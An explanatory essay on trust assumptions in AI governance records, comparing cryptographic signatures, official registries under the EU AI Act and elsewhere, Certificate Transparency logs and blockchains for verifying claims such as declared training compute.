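# When decentralized cryptographic verification beats trusted registries in AI governance

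## What do you have to trust when you check a record?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many of its rules depend on facts that outsiders cannot see. A newspaper reader cannot tell whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator. A customer cannot see which model a company's website uses, and a government cannot see how much computing a developer used for training or where a shipment of AI chips ended up. Somebody has to vouch for each of these facts, and everybody else has to decide whether to accept their word.

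The record is usually in a registry, a list of facts or permissions kept by one body, and people trust the list because they trust that body. Someone buying a house looks up the owner in the land register and rarely asks to see the old deeds. The buyer therefore relies on the office that runs the register, and has little chance of noticing if a clerk accepts a forged deed or quietly changes an entry.

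With cryptography, the checker runs a calculation instead of asking a registry. The check still rests on trust assumptions, which are the things a checker must take on faith for any check to mean what it appears to mean. A cryptographic scheme can remove some of these assumptions, shift others to a different party and leave the rest unchanged. Promoters who advertise such schemes as needing no trust at all are exaggerating.

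### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies functions that turn a message of practically any length into a string of 160 to 512 bits. One of these, SHA-256, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Changing "dog" to "cog" gives a result that begins e4c4d8f3. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a given hash, or find two different files that share one. Someone who knows the correct hash of an AI model can therefore download the model from a stranger, compute the hash and learn whether the file is the right one. But they need to get the correct hash from another source, because if the stranger supplied both, a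 match shows only that the file and hash belong together.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and shares the public one freely. In most schemes, the signer then computes the file's hash and uses a signing algorithm to produce a signature from the hash and the private key. The person checking recomputes the hash from the file they received and runs it through a second algorithm with the signature and the public key. The check fails if the file has changed or if the signature was made with a different key. A phone that already holds a software company's public key can use this method to decide whether an update is genuine, whichever server delivered it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) also describes signatures as evidence that a recipient can show to a third party, so the signer cannot easily disown the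 message later.

These checks connect a file to a key, but they don't show who holds the key. NIST gives the example of an impostor who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. The signature would pass, because verification doesn't test whether the key belongs to the President.

A certificate authority is an organisation that issues signed certificates to vouch that a public key belongs to a named party. When a browser opens a bank's website, it receives a certificate for the bank's key and checks that an authority it recognises signed it. The browser can do this only because somebody has given it a trust list of the certificate authorities whose certificates it accepts.

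The European Union's 2014 law on certificate authorities, eIDAS, shows how much a digital signature depends on ordinary administration. Before issuing a "qualified" certificate, an authority must verify the applicant's identity, for example by meeting the person or the company's authorised representative face to face. Auditors examine the authority at least every 24 months. If a key is stolen and its owner asks the authority to revoke the certificate, or withdraw it before it expires, the authority must publish the revocation within 24 hours. A national supervisory body decides which authorities qualify and can withdraw that status. Each member state publishes the results as a trust list, which is itself a registry, so checking a qualified signature cryptographically still involves trusting a government.

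Two more tools extend these ideas from files to computations. In attestation, hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing anything else about its inputs.

### Cryptographic is one thing, decentralized another

A check is cryptographic when it relies on mathematics that the checker can rerun. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a university-led research group on cryptocurrencies, defines a system as decentralized when no single entity, or small cluster of entities, can exert meaningful control over it. The survey also notes that attestation hardware and zero-knowledge proofs work with or without decentralization, though people who write about blockchains often treat the two properties as a pair.

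Some AI providers already use cryptographic systems that are entirely centralized. When a language model asks another program to search a database or run some code, the request is called a "tool call". *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, found that two of four large vendors sign these calls. Google's Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing from the next request, which protects the conversation against tampering. But Google both makes and checks the signatures, so an outside auditor still has to ask Google whether they are valid. The taxonomy therefore classes the result as continuity and integrity that the provider authenticates, "not third-party-verifiable provenance".

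Checking can also be decentralized without cryptography, as when observers from rival parties each tally the same ballots at an election count. No single party controls the result. Allen and colleagues describe a computerized version. A blockchain is a record that many parties keep jointly, with no single operator, agreeing on its contents by a fixed procedure. Programs that run on a blockchain cannot look up a stock price themselves, so a committee of independent servers does it for them. Each server fetches the price separately, a further step filters and combines the answers, and the result is reliable as long as the share of dishonest servers stays below some limit, such as a third. Real committees do sign their messages, but a signature only identifies the server that sent a price. The difficulty of corrupting enough servers at once is what protects the user.

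Cryptography gives the checker better evidence, and decentralization raises the number of people who would have to fail or collude. A system can have both and still require a good deal of trust. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme for checking that a contractor trained an AI model as agreed. The contractor posts hashes of its training evidence to a blockchain before a random draw decides which stretches of the run a committee will examine. The scheme rests on six assumptions, including that a majority of the committee is honest, that someone honestly set the boundary for an acceptable result before the work started, and that the contractor keeps the underlying evidence available in case of a dispute. The paper treats attacks that corrupt most of the committee as out of scope.

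### Seven trust assumptions

The things that a checker may have to take on faith fall under seven headings.

1. Identity: the key, or the account or letterhead that does the same job, belongs to the party whose name is on it.
2. Truth of the entry: what someone recorded was true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches the New York weather from a named website. Cryptography can establish that the report came from that site and cannot establish that it is raining in New York.
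3. Honesty of the record keeper: whoever holds the record has not altered, backdated or suppressed entries, and shows everyone the same version.
4. Completeness: everything that should be on record is on record. A list can mislead badly even if every entry on it is accurate.
5. Security of keys and devices: nobody has stolen a signing key or tampered with the machines that make and check the record. NIST makes the security of any signature system depend on keeping private keys secret.
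6. Soundness of the mathematics: nobody can forge a signature without the key or find a second file with the same hash. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 signature standard to resist a large quantum computer.
7. Fairness of admission and expulsion: whoever decides which participants count applies the rules evenly. An honest company with a flawless signature gets nowhere if the keeper of the trust list has refused its certificate authority for a bad reason.

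The second and fourth are the hardest to address with cryptography, because they concern events that happened before anyone computed a hash. Moving the record to a blockchain does not help with either. As Allen and colleagues put it, a blockchain offers "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth", and it permanently preserves any false claim entered into it.

### A company declares its training compute

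All seven matter under the EU's AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists a company's obligations above that threshold: it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The company must also notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The regulator's first evidence therefore comes from the company, which benefits from a low figure.

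Suppose the regulator asks a company about its new model, and the company reports on an online form that training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, 10% below the threshold.

With a plain form, the regulator identifies the sender by an e-mail address or a password, so anyone who has broken into the account can file in the company's name. The regulator keeps the completed form in its database. An official could change the 9 to a 12, or the company could insist a year later that it had typed a different number, and neither side could prove its version. Deciding who can file is simple, because the regulator chooses who gets an account. The form itself does not depend on any mathematics being sound.

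The figure is a harder problem, and it is uncertain even when the company is honest. The company can estimate it from its hardware. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations in about three weeks. Or it can calculate from the model's design how many operations training requires. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's guidelines accept either method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. At that margin, a declared 9 × 10²⁴ is compatible with a true figure anywhere between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵. A company could therefore report in good faith that it was under the threshold when it was over it, and a company that meant to deceive could understate the figure by more.

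Whether the record is complete is a separate question. The company may have left some computing out of the total, such as the computing another model used to generate training data, or it may have trained a second model and told nobody. Erben and colleagues treat checking declared amounts and searching for undeclared runs as distinct tasks. Comparing the hardware estimate with the design estimate can expose a wrong number on a form, but it can't reveal a run for which no form exists. For finding those runs, they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

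Now the company sends the same form with an electronic seal, which in EU law is the corporate counterpart of a personal signature. Its software hashes the form, signs the hash with the company's private key and attaches the certificate. The regulator's software looks up the certificate authority on the trust list, confirms that the certificate hasn't been revoked, recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

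Proof of the company's identity now depends on a certificate authority that checked its representative before issuing the certificate, rather than on a password. The regulator also needs less trust as record keeper, because an official who changes the 9 to a 12 breaks the seal and the company cannot deny having sent the original. The official can still lose the form or say that it never arrived. The regulator must also make two assumptions that hardly mattered before, that the signature algorithm is sound and that the company has guarded its private key. A thief who has the key can file forms that pass every test until someone notices and the authority revokes the certificate. It also matters more which certificate providers are admitted, because a seal has full legal standing only if its certificate comes from a provider on a member state's trust list or from a foreign provider that the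 Union has recognised.

The number has not been altered, but if training really took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the regulator holds a false statement from a reliably identified author. European law also separates integrity from accuracy. Under eIDAS, a qualified electronic seal creates a legal presumption of "integrity of the data" and of "correctness of the origin", but no presumption that the sealed content is accurate. Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals* gives the current text, which kept this wording after the 2024 amendment. The law does presume that the date and time on a qualified electronic time stamp are right. The difference makes sense, because the provider that issues the stamp reads the time from its own accurate clock, while no seal provider was in the data centre when the company trained its model.

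Completeness has not moved either, since a company that wants to hide a training run will not seal a form about it.

The signature can still give a company some indirect reason to report truthfully, because a company that cannot disown a false figure has more to fear from an investigation. The Commission has the means to hold one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation has set out since 10 August 2026 how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models, how providers must technically give access to them, and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine. But the threat of an investigation works only if investigators can find out how much computing the company really used. For that they need access to its chips, its logs or the people who ran them, and a sealed form gives them none of these.

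## What do official AI registries know, and who told them?

A regulator that holds one company's sealed form can question that company, but a registry of AI systems is meant to show officials and the public which systems exist. Britain, China and the Netherlands run such registries, and EU law requires one. In every case, the organisations that build or use the systems supply the information.

### The EU database

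The AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they serve certain purposes in eight sensitive areas, including education, policing and the management of workers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of Article 49, which sets out who must register. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, must register itself and the system in an EU database before launch. A public authority that uses the system must register that use. Providers must also register systems in the sensitive areas that they themselves have judged not to be high-risk. Police, migration and border systems go into a section closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

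Springlex's *Annex VIII* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original registration form, lists what a registry entry contains. The provider of a high-risk system gives its contact details, the product's trade name and purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and the countries where it is available. The provider also uploads its declaration that the system meets the law. A public authority adds a summary of its own assessment of how the system affects people's fundamental rights.

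*Article 71* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to set up and maintain the database, while providers and authorities enter the data. It doesn't assign anyone to check an entry before it appears. The form has a field for a certificate from an outside assessor, but providers in seven of the eight high-risk areas currently assess their own systems, so the field will usually be blank.

Failing to register a high-risk system carries a penalty on paper. Sorena's *EU AI Act FAQ*, a compliance guide, puts the maximum fine for breaching this and most other duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

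The database does not exist yet. The Euractiv article *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission now plans to open it in the second half of 2027.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The regulation postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them and the duties of the companies involved. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the eight sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

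Article 49 is in the fifth section, which the Omnibus did not postpone. It therefore falls under the Act's general start date, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives as 2 August 2026. The text could therefore imply, as Henning notes, that companies have been required since August to register in a database that nobody has built.

A company could argue that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so it has nothing to register. The European Commission seems to take a similar view, since its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes registration as one of the obligations for high-risk systems and dates those obligations from December 2027. The amended law doesn't settle the matter.

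The Omnibus also shortened the form for providers that exempt themselves. The Commission had proposed dropping their registration altogether. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, argued that authorities might then not know which providers had exempted themselves, and could hardly ask them for their reasons. Parliament and the member states kept the duty to register but deleted two lines from the form: the summary of the provider's grounds and the list of countries where the system is on sale. A provider still has to state which legal condition it relies on. Someone looking up a CV-sorting tool will therefore learn that its maker considers it, say, a narrow procedural aid, but not why. The Omnibus justifies the cut as a way to reduce costs. National authorities can still request the full assessment, as the Omnibus notes, but the public cannot.

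The longest-lasting gap comes from older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules begin falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays much the same may never appear in the database. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who warned that this rewards companies for launching early, especially with the riskiest systems, which carry the most obligations.

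### Three registries with entries in them

Britain's registry covers the government's own tools. According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article published by the OECD, the government introduced the standard in November 2021 as a template in which public bodies describe how an algorithmic tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions about citizens. In February 2024 ministers made it mandatory for central departments. Asked in Parliament whether the government keeps a register of its AI systems, the minister pointed to these records (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). They cover tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public.

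Each department writes its own record and can claim an exemption on grounds such as national security. The standard is government policy and carries no fine, but PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that departments must now comply with it under the rules for approving digital spending.

The UK's algorithmic transparency register filled slowly at first. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), an official blog post, counted 59 records in May 2025. Of these, 53 had arrived in the previous twelve months, so the first two and a half years had produced only six. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported that central government accounted for only 18 records nearly a year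 after the standard became mandatory. An official quoted in Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* explained that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. Staff had to go round the departments in phases and help them.

By August 2026, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus*, a collection of every published record, held 136 records from 73 public bodies. That is about five new records a month since May 2025, compared with four or five a month in the year before. The link to spending approval doesn't seem to have sped up publication much, although the pace might have dropped without it.

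The British figures can't show how many records are missing, because nobody knows how many tools should have one. Dutch auditors did produce a figure of that kind. The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. Public bodies wrote their own entries, at first voluntarily and with no penalty for staying out. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of those, about twenty, were in the register. The true total may be higher than 433, since the organisations chose what to report to the auditors.

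China has gone furthest in requiring companies to file. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise the public have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. They describe the algorithm's type and use, and submit a self-assessment. Since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the public have had a similar duty, with a security assessment. The regulator reviews the documents before it issues a filing number. If a provider used false material to obtain a filing, the regulator can cancel it and fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed this process, and the list has grown since.

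Chinese services must also display the name and filing number of the model they use, so customers can notice if either is missing. This helps make the list more complete for public services, but the rule doesn't cover companies' internal tools. But the regulator that decides which services to list also enforces China's political rules on content, and an applicant it rejects for a bad reason has little chance of an independent hearing.

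### What an official can do that a calculation cannot

The best argument for registries is that a public authority can act when the record is wrong or when someone refuses to contribute to it. The Commission's AI Office enforces parts of the Act, and the Omnibus gave it exclusive charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them. A company that does not submit can face payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

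Developers of large models can't fully protect themselves by staying silent either. Under Article 52, the Commission can itself classify a model as having systemic risk if it learns of one that nobody has notified, but finding out is difficult. The AI Office has had its inspection powers only since the summer of 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use them. British experience suggests that a filing duty does little until somebody chases those who haven't filed, and the Dutch audit suggests that asking directly uncovers far more than an open invitation to report.

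Registries can also correct mistakes. EU providers must keep their entries up to date, and the AI Office can act on outside complaints and order the companies it supervises to fix a breach. On a blockchain, a false claim stays on the record, and people can only add a correction after it. But someone has to spot an error before a registry can correct it. Rejected applicants, competitors and researchers are best placed to notice that a company has wrongly exempted its hiring tool, and the Omnibus removed the company's reasoning from the entry they would read.

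Appeals are better developed, at least for companies. An assessor that suspends or withdraws a system's certificate must give its reasons, and the provider can appeal. If the AI Office imposes a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it. A job applicant can complain to an authority, but the registration rules contain no procedure for contesting an entry.

One advantage of a registry is that it can show sensitive facts to inspectors and hide them from everyone else. The closed section of the EU's registry, which covers police and migration systems, seems designed to do this. Yet Article 49 excludes the description of a system's data and operating logic from that section, even though the public entry for an ordinary hiring tool includes it. The few officials with access will therefore read less there about a police system than anyone can read online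 about a hiring tool. They can still demand the technical file, but they can't judge from the registry whether it is worth demanding.

### When one keeper is enough

A registry requires its users to trust one body, the keeper, for several things. The keeper vouches for identity by deciding who gets an account, and it applies the rules of admission. It also controls the machines that hold the record, and it could alter or lose entries. The truth of each entry and the completeness of the registry still depend on the people who file, unless the keeper or another authority inspects. The registry relies on sound cryptography only for supporting tasks, such as protecting passwords.

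This arrangement is reasonable when the keeper answers to a court or a parliament, people gain little by lying to it, and inspections are cheap. The British records meet these conditions fairly well. A department gains little from describing its tool falsely, and Parliament and journalists can press it for answers. It is more likely to file late or not at all, which a cryptographic check on the records would not reveal.

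Commercial high-risk systems are a harder case because providers have a strong motive to wrongly exempt their products and escape most of the Act's requirements. But these products are fairly easy to inspect because they are on sale. A regulator can find customers, read the instructions and test the software. With enough inspections, an ordinary registry should work. Such a registry is much less suited to self-reported training compute or the location of AI chips, where a false answer can bring large benefits and checking it may require access to a data centre, possibly in another country.

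Readers must still trust the registry's keeper to be honest. Article 71 doesn't require the Commission to preserve earlier versions of an entry, so a company could reword the stated purpose of its system after a scandal and the database might show only the new text. But the article does require the public part to be machine-readable, so anyone can download it every week and compare the copies. Tesseract Academy has similarly gathered the British records into its own collection. Several matching independent copies would reveal an unannounced change without any cryptography. Nobody outside government can check the closed section on police and migration systems this way.

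## Can a public log or a blockchain replace a trusted record keeper?

The web has used independent copies of records on a far larger scale than any AI registry, to track the certificates that browsers rely on. For years, each certificate authority kept a private list of the certificates it had issued. If a hacked or careless authority issued one to an impostor, the owner of the real website had no reliable way to find out.

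### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for ordinary websites and Dutch government services, as well as "qualified" certificates with the legal force of a handwritten signature. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the break-in that destroyed trust in the company. An intruder entered its web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and by the end of the month believed the trouble was over.

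DigiNotar had missed at least one fraudulent certificate. On 28 August somebody published a DigiNotar certificate that covered Google's google.com addresses. Attackers had used it for weeks to intercept connections between Google and its users, whose browsers accepted the certificate because DigiNotar was on their trust lists. Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server had received such requests about this one from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

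The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not tell whether there were more. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them, so a clean log did not show that no false certificates had been issued. Since nobody could list all the false certificates, software makers had to remove DigiNotar from their trust lists altogether, and its honest customers' certificates stopped being trusted too.

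### How a transparency log works

Under Certificate Transparency, first published in 2013, certificate authorities no longer control the list of certificates. They submit their certificates to public logs, which several organisations run and anyone can read. A log's operator must be able to prove that a given certificate is in the log and that nobody has removed or altered an older one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes both proofs, which use a Merkle tree to condense any number of entries into a single hash.

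Suppose a log holds seven certificates, numbered 0 to 6. The operator hashes each one, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. Each label below shows which certificates a hash covers.

```
              0-6
            /     \
         0-3       4-6
        /   \     /   \
      0-1   2-3  4-5   6
      / \   / \  / \
     0   1 2   3 4   5
```

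The operator signs and publishes the top hash, called the root. If someone altered certificate 3, hash 3 would change, and so would hashes 2-3 and 0-3 and the root.

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: 2, 0-1 and 4-6. The checker hashes certificate 3 and combines the result with hash 2 to get 2-3. Combining that with 0-1 gives 0-3, and combining that with 4-6 gives a root. If this root matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. Faking a proof would require finding different data with the same hash.

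The proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log with 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion, has 30 levels, so its proofs contain 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Without the tree, the checker would have to download the hashes of all the entries, about 34 gigabytes.

A consistency proof lets an auditor detect an operator who swaps out an old certificate and signs a new root. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log held six certificates, and it now holds seven. The operator sends the hashes 0-3, 4-5 and 6. The auditor combines 0-3 with 4-5, which should give the old root, then combines 4-5 with 6 to get 4-6, and 0-3 with 4-6, which should give the new root. Both calculations use the same hashes for the six old certificates, so if both roots match, those six have not changed. For the log of a billion entries,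 a consistency proof never needs more than 31 hashes.

The logs help only if authorities submit their certificates, which browsers enforce. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed and dated promise to include it, conventionally within 24 hours. The authority usually embeds these promises in the finished certificate. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from at least two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome treats certificates that don't meet these requirements as invalid, so an authority that skipped the logs would be selling certificates that fail in a leading browser. According to the certificate authority DigiCert, Google required logging for the most strictly vetted type of certificate from 2015 and for the other types from April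 2018, nearly seven years after the DigiNotar breach.

Monitors are programs that regularly copy every new log entry and search for names that their users care about. If monitors and browser checks had been in place during the DigiNotar attack, Chrome would have rejected an unlogged certificate, and a logged one would have been visible to Google within about a day. The intruder could still have used a logged certificate until then, because a log accepts any certificate that a recognised authority has signed, and DigiNotar's signature on the false ones was genuine.

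### What the logs exposed

Opera's *Misissued certificates* recounts that in 2015 Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate it had never ordered. Symantec, a large American certificate authority, had created it during testing. Symantec then disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates for five organisations without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), a post by a Google engineer, reported that Google found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec audited itself again and announced another 164 certificates, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Although Symantec had all its internal records, it needed outsiders to point out that its count was wrong.

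Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. In March 2017 the Chrome team announced that it would gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates, as CircleID's *Google to distrust Symantec issued certificates amid misuse* (2017) reported. The team had concluded that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec objected strongly, but Google decides which certificates Chrome accepts.

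A more recent case went much less well. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that the internet company Cloudflare runs to look up website addresses for millions of devices. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which operates logs and sells monitoring, learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the reasons. The company's alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, its filters couldn't handle the volume of legitimate entries, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy. Staff also misjudged the first two outside reports.

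Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Chrome and Firefox users with default settings were safe in any case because neither browser trusts Fina, but Microsoft's trust list included it. Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Most programs that look up internet addresses accept unlogged certificates, so Fina did not have to log these.

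### Who watches the log?

Monitoring all the logs takes a lot of storage. The monitoring company SSLMate reports in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* that its database of log contents is 51 terabytes. Few website owners could keep such a copy, so most depend on a monitoring company and have to trust it to report what it finds.

A log operator can also cheat without breaking any proof by keeping two versions of the log. The victim's browser receives the version with the false certificate, and the monitors receive the version without it. Each version has a valid root and valid proofs. Because of this attack, called a split view, Laurie and colleagues concede that users must treat each log "as a trusted third party". People can detect a split view by comparing the roots they have received. *Fortress* (2026) explains that this works only if they have a channel the operator does not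 control, since an operator who carries their messages can alter those too. Engineers drafted a standard for such comparisons, called *Gossiping in CT*, but *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) lists the draft as expired since 2018.

Chrome's requirement of two operators reduces this risk, because a dishonest authority that wants to hide a certificate from monitors must also corrupt two independent logs. This provides a modest form of decentralization without a blockchain.

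But someone has to decide which logs count, and for Chrome that is Google. Google publishes a new list every day, and a copy of Chrome that hasn't been updated for 70 days stops enforcing the logging rule. Google also runs its own logs. Certificate Transparency therefore removes most of the need to trust a certificate authority's records, and leaves a few browser makers to decide who is admitted and who is expelled. They have used that power to protect users, but a small certificate authority that objects to a decision has no equivalent of the court that can review a fine from the EU's AI Office.

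Logs also cost money. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, runs several, and *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts their annual cloud bill at close to seven figures. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. People who tried to copy an entire log sometimes overloaded its database, and some logs failed to add certificates within the promised 24 hours, for which a browser can drop them. The replacement design stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 entries each, which are cheap to copy and serve, and adds each certificate to the log before returning a promise. An AI registry with a few thousand entries would have none of these problems.

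### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain protects old entries in much the same way as a log. It groups entries into blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. But a log's operator chooses the next entries, while a blockchain's participants have to agree on them.

On Bitcoin, computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes an enormous number of attempts. The winner adds the next block of entries and earns new coins and fees. The other computers accept the block only if it follows the rules. To rewrite an old entry, an attacker would have to redo the puzzle for its block and every later one faster than the rest of the network can add new blocks. Other blockchains choose who adds each block from participants who have put down a deposit, and can confiscate it if they cheat. Allen and colleagues describe the result as a public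 bulletin board on which every reader sees the same finished record and no small group can keep a valid entry off for long.

Digital money shows why this can be worth the trouble. A coin on such a system is an entry that its owner can sign over to someone else. The owner could sign the same coin over to two shopkeepers, and both signatures would be valid. A transparency log would eventually contain both transfers and a monitor would spot the conflict, but by then both shopkeepers might have handed over their goods. They need to know which transfer came first before they hand anything over. A bank can tell them, but if the users won't accept a bank, the participants have to agree on the order among themselves.

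The other good case is a dispute in which the record keeper is a party. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which concerns records of what AI agents did, uses Amazon's cloud logs as an example. Amazon supplies hashes that let customers check the logs, but customers still have to trust Amazon as operator, which is inadequate in a dispute with Amazon. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) objects to transparency logs in fraud detection because an administrator can delay an entry or keep it out of the log. The paper considers a blockchain strictly necessary against an insider who controls all the central machines, but accepts that a log may be the better trade-off against weaker threats.

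Even blockchain designers sometimes find the decision close. *BVI* (2026) describes a system that lets phones verify identity claims, and says that a signed list on an ordinary website "nearly does" the job. The weakness is that whoever serves the file could send out an old version, such as one from before an organisation lost its credentials. The paper accepts that a transparency log would solve this, but prefers a blockchain to avoid depending on a log operator.

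One drawback of a blockchain is that every participant that validates it repeats every calculation, as Allen and colleagues note. Its contents are also public unless the designers add further cryptography. Wüst and Gervais's *Do you need a Blockchain?* compares Bitcoin's roughly seven transactions a second with peaks of more than fifty thousand on the Visa card network. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries a second for a Merkle log, against hundreds to low thousands for earlier blockchain systems. That comparison favors the log, which ran on a single machine with no network delays. Speed hardly matters for registries of AI systems, though. At seven transactions a second, Bitcoin could process one for each of Britain's 136 algorithm records in about twenty seconds.

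### Does an AI registry need one?

Wüst and Gervais, two computer scientists then at ETH Zurich, reduced the choice to a chain of questions:

1. Do you need to store data? If not, you need no database of any kind.
2. Does more than one party write to it? If not, use an ordinary database.
3. Is there a trusted third party that is always online? If so, let that party keep the record.
4. Do you know who all the writers are? If not, use an open blockchain such as Bitcoin, which anyone can join.
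5. Do all the writers trust one another? If so, they can share an ordinary database. If not, use a "permissioned" blockchain, which only approved parties can write to.
6. Does the public need to check the record? This decides whether outsiders can read the permissioned blockchain.

The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems stops at the third question because the Commission will keep it, even though thousands of companies will write to it. Britain's records stop there too. David Gerard, a critic of blockchains, thinks even this test approves too many of them. In *Do you need a Blockchain?*, Gerard (2018) argues that real projects almost always have a trusted party or central administrator, so practically nobody needs a permissioned blockchain. He objects mainly to distributing records, and thinks cryptographic protection against tampering deserves wider use.

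The chart has no branch for a transparency log, which suits a keeper whom people trust to run the record but whose tampering they still want to be able to detect. The Commission could publish a signed root of the EU database every day. If a company then reworded its entry after a scandal, the old text would stay in the record, and officials could not remove it without breaking the next consistency proof. The closed section on police and migration systems could have a root too, because a root reveals none of the entries beneath it. An inspector could later check that nobody had rewritten an entry since a given date.

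Certificate Transparency's logs are nearly complete because Chrome refuses unlogged certificates, and a website that wants visitors has to work in Chrome. This would be much harder to copy for AI. AI products pass through some similar checkpoints, such as app stores and government purchasing offices, which could reject a product without a registry entry. The same method suits signed AI models and the software on AI servers. But a company's private training run never has to pass a checkpoint that the public can see.

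The case for a blockchain looks stronger for declarations between rival states, but a shared log that both sides sign could serve instead. Suppose the United States and China agreed to tell each other about large training runs. Neither would accept a register that the other kept, they might not agree on a neutral keeper, and they would not trust each other's entries. Wüst and Gervais's questions then lead to a permissioned blockchain. But a blockchain's main strength is that a majority can settle disagreements, which is of little use with only two parties. Each government could instead sign its own declarations, keep a full copy of a shared log and countersign every new root. Either could then prove what the other had declared and when.

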